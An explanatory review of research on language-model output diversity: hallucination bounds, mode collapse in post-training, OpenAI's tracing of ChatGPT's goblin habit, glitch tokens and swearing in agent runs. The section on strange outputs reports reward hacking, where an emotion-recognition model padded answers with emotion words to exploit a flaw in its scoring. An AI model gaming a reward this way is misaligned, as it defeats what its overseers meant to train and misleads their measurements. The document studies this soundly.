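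The argument needs a procedure that decides whether the learner can output a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that such a procedure exists for any system that generates text one token at a time, including current language models. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), the same three researchers removed this requirement. They also considered learners that may miss a finite number of valid strings. Such learners can succeed on somewhat more lists, but still not on the regular languages or the list of integers above.

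These theorems don't show that any particular product had to become less varied. They are about which outputs are possible, not how probable they are. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a language model sampled without truncation can produce any string. By the definitions above, it has complete breadth and always hallucinates. Even a model that recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid 99.9% of the time would have complete breadth if every other car had some tiny probability. The mode collapse that users notice is a concentration of probability, which these definitions ignore. (Truncation does make some outputs impossible, and it involves a similar trade-off between validity and variety.)

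### How often a model must be wrong

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) did consider probabilities. They studied arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. A model is *calibrated* if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that probability in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction.

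Some true facts are missing from any training set. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next real fact will be new. A calibrated model must put about that much probability on statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of those are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. With probability at least 99%, and under an assumption that no unseen fact is much more probable than the others, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

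hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where M is the share of facts that appear once and n is the number of training examples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model trains on a million lunch reports, half of which contain a fact that appears nowhere else. The third term is negligible because there are so many possible false reports, and the last term is 0.007. At least 49% of the lunch reports the model generates will then be false.

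A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration, for example by repeating only the lunch reports it saw in training. Kalai and Vempala point out that post-training reduced hallucination in GPT-4 but made the model less calibrated on a multiple-choice test. This fits the view that a model must lose some variety to become reliable, but almost all the variety lost in the lunch example was error.

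The bound also doesn't apply to much of the sameness described earlier. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretrained models to hallucinate facts that appear several times in the data, or facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. Popular cars appear many times in the data, so a language model can recommend different ones without inventing any. In fiction, invented details such as a character's lunch aren't errors, so the bound doesn't explain why so many stories have a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

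Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by being badly calibrated. Under Kalai and Vempala's basic assumptions, they proved that this works only if the model never outputs anything outside its training data. They call the probability of going outside the data the *innovation rate*. If at most F statements are true and U statements are absent from the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

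hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate · (1 − F / (δU))

With 1,000 true statements, a million unseen ones and δ = 0.01, at least 90% of the probability that the model puts on unseen statements goes to false ones. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps generating unseen statements.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can separate correct unseen sums from incorrect ones. Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment in which the assumption probably didn't hold. They trained simple models, which generate each word based on the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review. Across the models, the share of texts that failed this test closely tracked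 the share that were new. But these simple models produce a lot of gibberish, and Das and Srivastava say it's unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

The size of the effect is also uncertain for Kalai and Vempala's bound. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the bound empirically and found that the weights of rare facts and miscalibration varied widely with the model and the data.

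### Partial coverage and occasional errors

Complete breadth is an extreme demand, since a model that missed a single valid story would fail it. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) replaced it with *density*, the share of K that the learner outputs over the whole game. With the strings of K in a fixed order, this is the share of the first n strings that the learner ever outputs, as n grows. The conflict largely disappears on this measure. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) recount their earlier proof that for every countable list, some learner eventually stops making errors and still reaches a density of at least 1/2. No learner can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal half of the strings first.

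This is less reassuring for a deployed model, because its fixed weights make it more like a learner stopped at one moment. In the integer game, a learner can cover more and more negative numbers as the adversary reveals them, but at any moment it still misses infinitely many.

A learner can also cover a good share of K overall and still leave large gaps. Suppose a learner outputs every positive integer except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for each k. The missing share shrinks towards zero, but the gaps keep getting longer. Kleinberg and Wei proved that for some lists, every learner that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions of K almost empty. They interpret a region as a group of related texts that lie close together in an embedding space. A model could therefore cover many kinds of story and still produce almost no rural comedies.

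The results so far set no time limit on the learner. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives every string a deadline that depends on its place in an order of preference. If the deadline is the square of the rank, for example, the tenth string must appear by step 100. The paper constructs a list on which every learner that eventually stops making errors has a density of zero, however generous the deadlines are. The adversary makes K look like a much smaller language for a long time. A learner that avoids errors has to stay inside the smaller language, and by the time the adversary reveals more, most of the deadlines have passed.

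Allowing a few errors changes this. Ganju and colleagues proved that a learner that may keep making errors, at a rate that falls towards zero, can reach the best possible density of 1/2 for any deadlines that grow faster than in proportion to rank. With squared deadlines, the number of errors by step t has to grow faster than √t. If it grew as t^0.6, the learner would make about 4,000 errors in its first million outputs, or 0.4%, and the share would keep falling. In this setting, a learner has to narrow its output severely to eliminate errors altogether, but it can avoid this by tolerating a small and shrinking error rate.

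But tolerating errors doesn't always help. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let learners make errors forever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they found a collection of languages that a learner can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. For another collection, no error rate lets the learner cover more than a negligible share of K. These collections are uncountable, meaning their languages can't be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any collection of languages defined by grammars or computer programs is countable, so these results are less relevant to practical systems than those of Ganju and colleagues.

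### Learning from invalid examples

In all these games, the learner sees only valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for every countable list, the learner can achieve both consistency and breadth if it also sees invalid strings labelled as such.

In the integer example, the learner can start by assuming that K is all integers. If that's true, it never sees an invalid number and its guess stays right. If K is −5 and upward, the adversary must eventually show −6 labeled invalid and −5 labeled valid. Only one candidate fits both labels, so the learner can now output every valid number and no invalid ones.

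Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that feedback during post-training, which can include invalid examples, may reduce hallucination while limiting mode collapse. Das and Srivastava likewise suggest that feedback could let a model keep innovating with fewer errors. This undermines the claim that better training couldn't have preserved both variety and reliability. But it doesn't show that any existing method preserves both, because the theorem assumes that every invalid string eventually appears with a correct label, while real post-training covers only a tiny fraction of possible outputs.

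Whether losing variety makes a model more reliable also depends on the kind of feedback. A test that rejects a broken program identifies an invalid output, but a preference between two answers often ranks one valid answer above another. If someone prefers Golden Crust to Morning Loaf as a bakery name, preference training may make the model suggest Morning Loaf less often. Its answers will then be less varied but no more reliable.

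## The case that lost variety is a defect of post-training

When a base model gives many wrong answers, post-training can remove a lot of variety harmlessly. The lost variety is a defect of post-training only if the model also loses valid answers, and if the loss comes from the weights rather than from how outputs are sampled.

### From preference training to the "Artificial Hivemind"

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Later researchers disagreed about which stage of training was responsible. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that O'Mahony and colleagues blamed the reward step in creative tasks, Dang and colleagues blamed supervised fine-tuning in reasoning tasks, and Peeperkorn and colleagues found that diversity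 in stories dropped most at direct preference optimization (DPO).

The best-known evidence of sameness comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025 (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). The team collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and put 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1, and an embedding model scored how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

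Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The 50 most similar answers to one request, from a pool of answers by 25 models, came from about eight different models on average.

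The agreement between different companies' models is hard to explain if each model simply loses variety independently, since separate models might then settle on different outputs. Shared training data would explain it better, as would training on other models' outputs. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities but leave open what the cause is and whether it lies in pretraining or alignment.

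Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that a similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of sameness than it seems. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess sameness remains. Neither team has a usable set of human answers for comparison, so it is unknown how much of that excess is peculiar to models. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, and they might favour that metaphor too.

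The river metaphor was the original study's main illustration. The study described the answers to "Write a metaphor about time" as two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original team's responses and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers were highly concentrated around one idea instead of two, with a few rare alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

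Jiang and colleagues also looked for a cause in reward models. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The two agreed less when the researchers kept only answers that people had rated similarly. A reward model that scores one of two equally good answers higher would teach a language model to drop the other. Typicality bias, a preference among human raters for familiar-sounding text, could have the same effect. But the result is weak evidence that reward models reduce variety, because any imperfect score will correlate less with human ratings once the large differences in quality are gone.

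### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Testing only a finished model can't show when its outputs became less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras could trace this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* because the Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3's weights from every stage of training. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model and three series of models trained from it.

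The *Think* line reasons before answering, which it learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The *Instruct* line answers directly and learned from about 2.2 million examples drawn from more sources, including several versions of GPT. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six *RL-Zero* models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

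Every model generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
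| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score, the effective number of different answers, fell from about 3.4 out of a possible 16 to 1.8. All the models used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so differences in sampling settings don't explain the gaps. If anything, the shared settings understate the loss, because they made the base model about 11% less varied than its recommended settings did.

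The largest single loss came from supervised fine-tuning. That stage penalises a model for missing anything in its data, but a model that fully covers narrow data will still become narrow. If two teacher models begin nearly every summary in the same way, a student that copies them perfectly will do so too. Karouzos and colleagues give a similar explanation for the difference between the Think and Instruct models at the DPO stage. By then the Think model's answers were already so alike that preferred and rejected answers differed little, which left DPO little variety to remove, while the Instruct model still had some to lose.

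The comparison doesn't isolate the number of teachers, however. The Instruct line started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. Its −38% is therefore what remained after more training had reversed about two-fifths of a 62% loss. The broader data may have caused that recovery, or almost any further training might have increased variety in a model that had become so narrow. The two sets of examples also differ in whether they contain reasoning. Fine-tuning the base model separately on each set would have been a cleaner test. Both lines also finished with nearly the same variety, so the data seem to have affected when it was lost more than how much was left.

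*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* gives firmer evidence, from a controlled experiment, that the data matter. Springer, Advani and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on less varied topics wrote stories on less varied topics. The same happened when the researchers changed the number of personas. The training method and the amount of data stayed fixed, so the narrower data must have caused the narrower output.

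### More words, fewer ideas

In the Think line, word variety rose most on story prompts, where expectation-adjusted distinct went from 0.23 to 0.80 while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The two scores can move in opposite directions because a model can learn many ways to express one idea, and varied wording raises the first score even when the idea stays the same.

The rise in word variety may also reflect a weakness of the base model. The metric counts repeated phrases within one story as well as between stories, and base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. At its recommended settings, with a temperature of 1, the base model's word score on stories was 0.36 rather than 0.23. Post-training probably removed some of this repetition, which is an improvement, but it's easy to mistake the higher score for a wider range of stories.

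Questions about contested values had some of the largest losses of variety in meaning. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes such questions, both lines kept only 22% of the base model's variety. Answers can be good without giving every user the same view of a disputed subject. But the embedding scores don't show which views disappeared. An inference classifier still found slightly more contradiction than agreement among the Think model's PRISM answers, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether that was a real range of opinion or incoherence.

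### Answering without reasoning

The Think models write out their reasoning before each answer, which might make the answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning block, so that the models had to answer immediately. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the final Think model's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but its variety hardly changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. On stories, variety rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still far below the base model's 0.540.

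The paper's figures show that suppressing the reasoning increased the variety of the Think model's summaries, although its text states that variety recovered on no task. On Reddit posts, variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, but the rate at which a language-model judge preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries fell from 38.2% to 12.5%. On news articles, variety rose from 0.091 to 0.220 and the preference rate fell from 97.8% to 49.6%. Given these falls in preference, the regained variety was probably mostly error.

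For most tasks, then, the reasoning format isn't what makes the answers alike, and the cause is more likely to be in the weights. The paper also concludes that no change made only at inference can solve the problem, but one intervention can't establish that. The models had not been trained with reasoning removed in this way, and other parts of the format may matter. For instance, Yun and colleagues reported in 2025 that chat templates reduce variety.

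### Separating removed errors from lost answers

Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all 16 answers, then among the correct ones alone. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is

narrowing share = fall in variety among correct answers / fall in variety among all answers

For the finished Instruct model, the paper's figures give these results.

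| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Narrowing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives lower shares, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP number looks like a mistake, since 38% is the table's share for removed errors.

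The IFEval and MBPP results differ because of what counts as correct on each. An IFEval prompt might ask for a travel blog in exactly three paragraphs, and software checks only the number of paragraphs. The blog can be about any place, so correct answers can vary widely, and most of the loss occurs among them. An MBPP program has to return the right results, and many of the base model's more unusual programs didn't. Removing those incorrect programs accounts for over a third of the loss on MBPP.

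The IFEval result is weaker evidence of a defect than it looks. A rambling three-paragraph blog post passes the check, so some of the 91% may come from removing answers that had the right format but were bad in every other way. The HumanEval result, however, may understate the loss. The base model solved few of these problems, so its variety among correct programs was measured on a small set of probably easier problems, which may each have one obvious solution.

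A comparison of program structure supports the claim of real narrowing on MBPP. Among correct programs, the average difference in structure fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it stayed at the base model's 0.59 in Instruct and fell only to 0.53 in Think.

Narrowing also reduces the benefit of voting, in which a program asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80.4%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models with similar first-try accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning each got about 49% right on the first try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage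 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

### Better stories that are more alike

Stories have no answer key, so the split doesn't apply. A language-model judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's 97.3% of the time. But the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for the finished models.

Those who think improving quality requires losing variety can point out that most users ask for one story and want a good one. Much of the base model's variety may have come from stories that became incoherent or ignored the prompt. The RL-Zero models kept about 100% of the base model's variety on this task, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time, so they are not an example of better stories without lost variety.

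The reply is that the judge saw one pair of stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise a model for reusing a lighthouse keeper in the next story. Its preference for each story also doesn't show that the stories had to be alike to be good. The Instruct line suggests that they didn't have to be quite so alike. The judge preferred that line's stories 93.1% of the time after supervised fine-tuning alone. The two later stages added 4.2 percentage points to that rate and removed more than a quarter of the remaining variety. However, rates so close to 100% can hide further gains in quality, and a language model is an uncertain judge of fiction.

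### Changing the training

If narrowing is a defect of the training recipe, a different recipe should produce models that are equally good and more varied. Springer and colleagues tried this for supervised fine-tuning. They treat an answer y to a prompt x as the result of two choices, first what it will be about (z), and then how to write it:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z), summed over z

Here R gives the probability of each kind of content, and Q gives the probability of each text given that content. Fine-tuning should improve Q, because assistants need to write helpful answers. But pretraining learned R from a huge range of documents, and ordinary fine-tuning also replaces it with the narrower choices in the fine-tuning data.

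The paper's method, *annotation-anchored training*, is meant to leave R unchanged. During pretraining, tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" precede each passage, and the model learns to predict both the tags and the text. Fine-tuning examples also have tags, but the training loss excludes them, so the model learns how to answer given the tags without learning which tags to choose. In use, the model writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

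The researchers trained small models from scratch and had them write stories, then measured the entropy of labels for features such as character, place and genre. Higher entropy means more variety.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

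At the largest size, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety that ordinary fine-tuning had opened. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was nearly the same, 62.3% against 62.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K was 36.4% against 35.4%. At these sizes, most of the narrowing from supervised fine-tuning was therefore unnecessary for accuracy. The theorems about breadth don't rule this out, since they don't involve probabilities.

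The evidence for stories is more mixed. A language-model judge rated the annotated model's stories as more varied at a given level of quality. But one printed sample from that model reads oddly, with crime soaring, medicine declining and something similar happening to "the geographical context". The ordinary model's sample is more conventional, with a heroine called Alice whose heart is as vast as the ocean. The experiments also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the variety would survive preference training.

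When the 2.5-billion-parameter model skipped its tags, its score dropped to 7.01, almost as low as after ordinary fine-tuning. Its weights were the same with and without the tags, so a model can have a wide range of content in its weights and still give narrow answers when nothing leads it to choose from that range.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested a remedy for the reinforcement-learning stage. Its method, MoDA, starts from Qwen3-8B, a model that has already been through post-training. The system prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles, with an instruction as bare as "You are role 3". The six roles answer the same request, and each answer receives

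reward = a · quality + b · gate · distance + penalties

where a and b are weights. *Distance* is how far the answer is from the most similar of the other five, so one eccentric answer can't earn credit for five copies. *Gate* is 1 if a reward model's score for the answer reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold depends on the prompt, and comes from the scores of five answers by the original model. The penalties discourage excessive length, changes of language and other cheap ways to seem different.

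With the model's reasoning switched off, MoDA raised mean embedding distance on open-ended requests in the *Artificial Hivemind* collection from 0.132 to 0.482. DivPO, an earlier method that uses preference pairs to reward rare but good answers, reached 0.274. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the MoDA model gave 40 different shades, while the original gave about 18.

The model's average accuracy on seven general tests, taken without roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from three of the tests. GSM8K rose only from 84.5% to 86.7%, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82% to 81%. These scores are better evidence that the training did no general harm than that variety made the model more capable. Quality rose on NoveltyBench, from 4.58 to 5.47, but fell on two tests of scientific ideas, from 4.03 to 3.80 and from 4.25 to 3.96.

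The most useful evidence about causes comes from versions trained with part of the reward removed. Rewarding only quality left the trained model less varied than the original was when given the six role instructions. Rewarding only distance produced the most varied model of all, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. Reinforcement learning thus reduced or increased the same model's variety depending on what it rewarded, and the gate kept much of the added variety useful.

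The gate worked less well with reasoning switched on. Mean distance on the open-ended requests rose from 0.136 to 0.909, while quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. A distance of 0.909 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.09, which is close to the 0.11 or so that Schaeffer and colleagues measured between answers to unrelated prompts, using a different embedding model. So many of the varied answers had probably drifted from the request.

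## The case that strange outputs are learned in training

Training can make a model's outputs strange as well as alike. A reward may reinforce something its designers never intended, which the model then produces far too often. The best-documented example is ChatGPT's habit of bringing up goblins. Training may also leave something out, so that the model fails when a request depends on it. This is why some early models gave bizarre answers to certain obscure usernames.

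The flaw in a reward is sometimes easy to find. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes training a model to name the emotions a person is showing. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, so they cost nothing, while each further word might match an emotion in the reference answer. The model learned to give long lists of emotion words. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: the model earns a high reward through a flaw in the scoring, while doing something nobody wanted. The team responded with three alternative penalties for answers longer than the reference. If the answer has length m and the reference has length n, the penalties are

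1 / (m − n + 1),  n / m,  and  log n / log m

For a reference of three words and an answer of nine, these come to 0.14, 0.33 and 0.5, so the first is by far the harshest. The team could design such a remedy because it could see the flaw in its own scoring rule, whereas OpenAI had to trace a strange word back to the reward that produced it.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

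These increases only correlate with the release date. A new model differs from the last one in its data and its rewards, and people may also use it differently. OpenAI gave no base rate, so goblins may still have been rare in any one chat, and an outside test described in *goblin mode 24 hours later* seldom produced one. The fault was how often the model mentioned such creatures, which nobody can judge from one answer. A single mention is not an error, since programmers have joked about gremlins in their machines for decades and the word is part of ordinary English.

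The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt asking for a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

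OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have spread more evenly. But it doesn't show that training was responsible, because the prompt asked for whimsy and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. A comparison between models is stronger evidence. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 the use of "goblin" rose by 3,881.4% (about fortyfold) under Nerdy and fell by 3.2% under the default personality. If the prompt stayed roughly the same, it can't explain the rise by itself, and the difference probably lies in the weights.

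### The reward behind the habit

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs GPT models had produced during reinforcement learning. It compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

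Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks are better suited to goblins. It doesn't prove that the word itself raised the reward, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again, but it reported no such test.

For the training, however, the distinction hardly matters. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whole outputs that score well, including any words that happen to be in them. Under the objective described earlier for preference training, which subtracts β times a KL penalty from the reward, the best possible model has the probabilities

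π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If mentioning a goblin raises an answer's score by Δ, the odds of a mention grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, a Δ of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20. OpenAI hasn't published its objective or the value of Δ, so these numbers only illustrate how a slight preference can become a noticeable habit.

This is the strongest causal step in the investigation because it identifies a mechanism that would produce the goblins. But it doesn't explain the goblins that appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since OpenAI applied the reward only when that prompt was present.

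OpenAI looked for transfer by tracking how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions of goblins rose from 20 to 200 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 to 10 without it. Such transfer is plausible because the same weights produce both sets of answers, and reinforcement learning does not confine a change to the prompts used when it was rewarded.

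The parallel rise is only a correlation. Another reward in the same training run could have favoured mentions of creatures under every prompt. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have settled the question, but OpenAI described none. The blog's figure for the default personality also counts somewhat against transfer, since deployed GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins slightly less often with that personality than GPT-5.2 had. Other changes between the two models may have cancelled the effect, or the rates in OpenAI's training samples may not have carried over to ordinary conversations.

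### The loop through fine-tuning data

OpenAI attributes the further spread to a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often during training. Developers then reuse some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of outputs contains even more goblins.

OpenAI found some evidence for this in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. A wider search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These examples probably affected the model, since Springer and colleagues changed the variety of a model's stories just by changing the variety of its fine-tuning data. But OpenAI didn't report how much of the habit came through the loop and how much came directly from the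 reward.

Two later events help separate the prompt's effect from what the models learned in training. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers, so the prompt had been bringing out much of the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit occurred without the prompt. OpenAI added an instruction against goblins for GPT-5.5's use in Codex.

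Testing this explanation properly would require a model trained without the suspected causes. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. Counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 might show whether the changes worked, but OpenAI's account doesn't include them and none seem to be public. Even a drop wouldn't show whether the reward or the data had mattered more, because OpenAI changed both.

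Training is still by far the best explanation for the goblins. OpenAI found that a reward favoured them, that they became more common during training with that reward, and that the habit persisted without the prompt. Oks (2026) argues more generally, in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, that a system can't learn adaptively without picking up strange tics. That may be true, but it doesn't make any particular tic unavoidable. OpenAI could have rewarded playfulness and checked earlier which words the reward was favouring.

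### Tokens that training hardly touched

An unlearned token causes a different kind of trouble that depends on a particular input. Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary before training, with a program that turns frequent strings of characters in a sample of text into single tokens. If a string is common in that sample but almost absent from the training text, it gets its own token and the model barely learns what to do with it.

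The famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", from 2023. *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* (androidinsider.ru, 2026) reports that ChatGPT responded to the word with irrelevant answers, evaded the question or substituted another word. Many such *glitch tokens* were the names of Reddit users, which were in the data used to build the vocabulary but seldom appeared in the model's training.

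An engineer can look for tokens that never occurred in the training text by examining the model's weights, without prompting the model. A model represents each token it reads as a vector, a list of numbers. Many models keep a second vector for each token, which they use to score it as a possible next token. In these models, prediction errors change the first vector only when the token occurs in the training text. If it never occurs, the vector stays near its random starting point, or shrinks towards zero if the training method steadily reduces all weights.

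The scoring vectors leave a clearer trace. At each position in the training text, the gradient of the loss for token i's scoring vector is

(pᵢ − tᵢ) · h

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, tᵢ is 1 if that token came next and 0 otherwise, and h is the model's internal state at that point. Training moves the token's vector against this gradient. For an ordinary token, some updates pull the vector towards h and others push it away. For a token that never comes next, tᵢ is always 0, so every update pushes the vector away. These updates push the vectors of all the unused tokens in much the same directions, so the vectors end up similar.

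Engineers can use this to search for suspect tokens. Most vocabularies include a few spare tokens that the developers know they never used. An engineer can average the scoring vectors of those tokens and list the other tokens whose vectors are most similar. Sander Land and Max Bartolo published an automatic search of this kind in 2024. The listed tokens are only suspects, so the engineer then tests each one by asking the model to repeat it. If a token's input vector is almost random, the model is unlikely to identify the token, and even if it did, training has lowered the score it would need to write it.

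To tell a bad token from a hard question, an engineer can also put spaces between the letters of the word, so that the model reads it as a series of ordinary tokens. If the model then answers sensibly, it already had the knowledge and the token caused the failure.

### The word that made ChatGPT hiss

In autumn 2026, a similar story spread on Russian-language social media. An X user wrote that, during a doctor's appointment, she had asked ChatGPT to translate into Serbian a sentence containing the word "полупозвонок", a medical term for a malformed vertebra. She said ChatGPT "hissed" at her for three screens instead of translating it.

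The report is based on that one post. Herman Vologzhanin, who covered it for androidinsider.ru on 2 October, asked ChatGPT on his phone to translate a sentence with the same word and got a normal translation. He found no comment from OpenAI. He suggested a glitch token as a possible cause, but admitted he couldn't tell why her request had failed and his hadn't.

A glitch token seems unlikely here. The word joins the Russian for "half" to the ordinary word for a vertebra, and such a rare compound would normally be split into several common tokens. An untrained token should also cause trouble fairly reliably in the same model, because every request containing it passes the same bad vector to the network. But the two users may have had different versions of ChatGPT or written different sentences. Three screens of hissing could equally be a repetition loop or corrupted output from a serving fault.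 Without the model's version and some repeated trials, the story isn't evidence of any particular cause.

### Swearing at hard problems

The evidence for the next habit, swearing, comes from a testing company's records rather than from social media. Vals AI runs models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and write out their reasoning along the way. In November 2026, Connor Frank of Vals searched this reasoning and the models' messages for swear words. He left out the commands the models issued and the results that came back, and he excluded false matches such as the programming language Brainfuck and a gene called FucK.

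Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) covers one model, from the company Thinking Machines, in 2,655 runs on tasks from 13 benchmarks. The model wrote "fuck" in 50 of these runs, 48 of which had at least 200 steps. Of the 112 steps containing the word, 95 came in the second half of a run. Two runs that got stuck in loops account for 241 of the 316 total uses, so the total is misleading. In one of the two, while trying to find an asteroid's orbit, the model wrote a single reply of over 500,000 characters that repeated the same few sentences.

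A second study, Vals AI's _Who Else Gives a F*ck?_ (2026), extended the search to 102 models and 200,353 runs on 21 benchmarks. Only 14 models swore. MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, swore most often, in 8.2% of its runs, usually with "wtf". Inkling 2 Small followed at 4.8%. All 14 were released on or after July 16, 2026, and the 44 models released earlier never swore in 60,949 runs.

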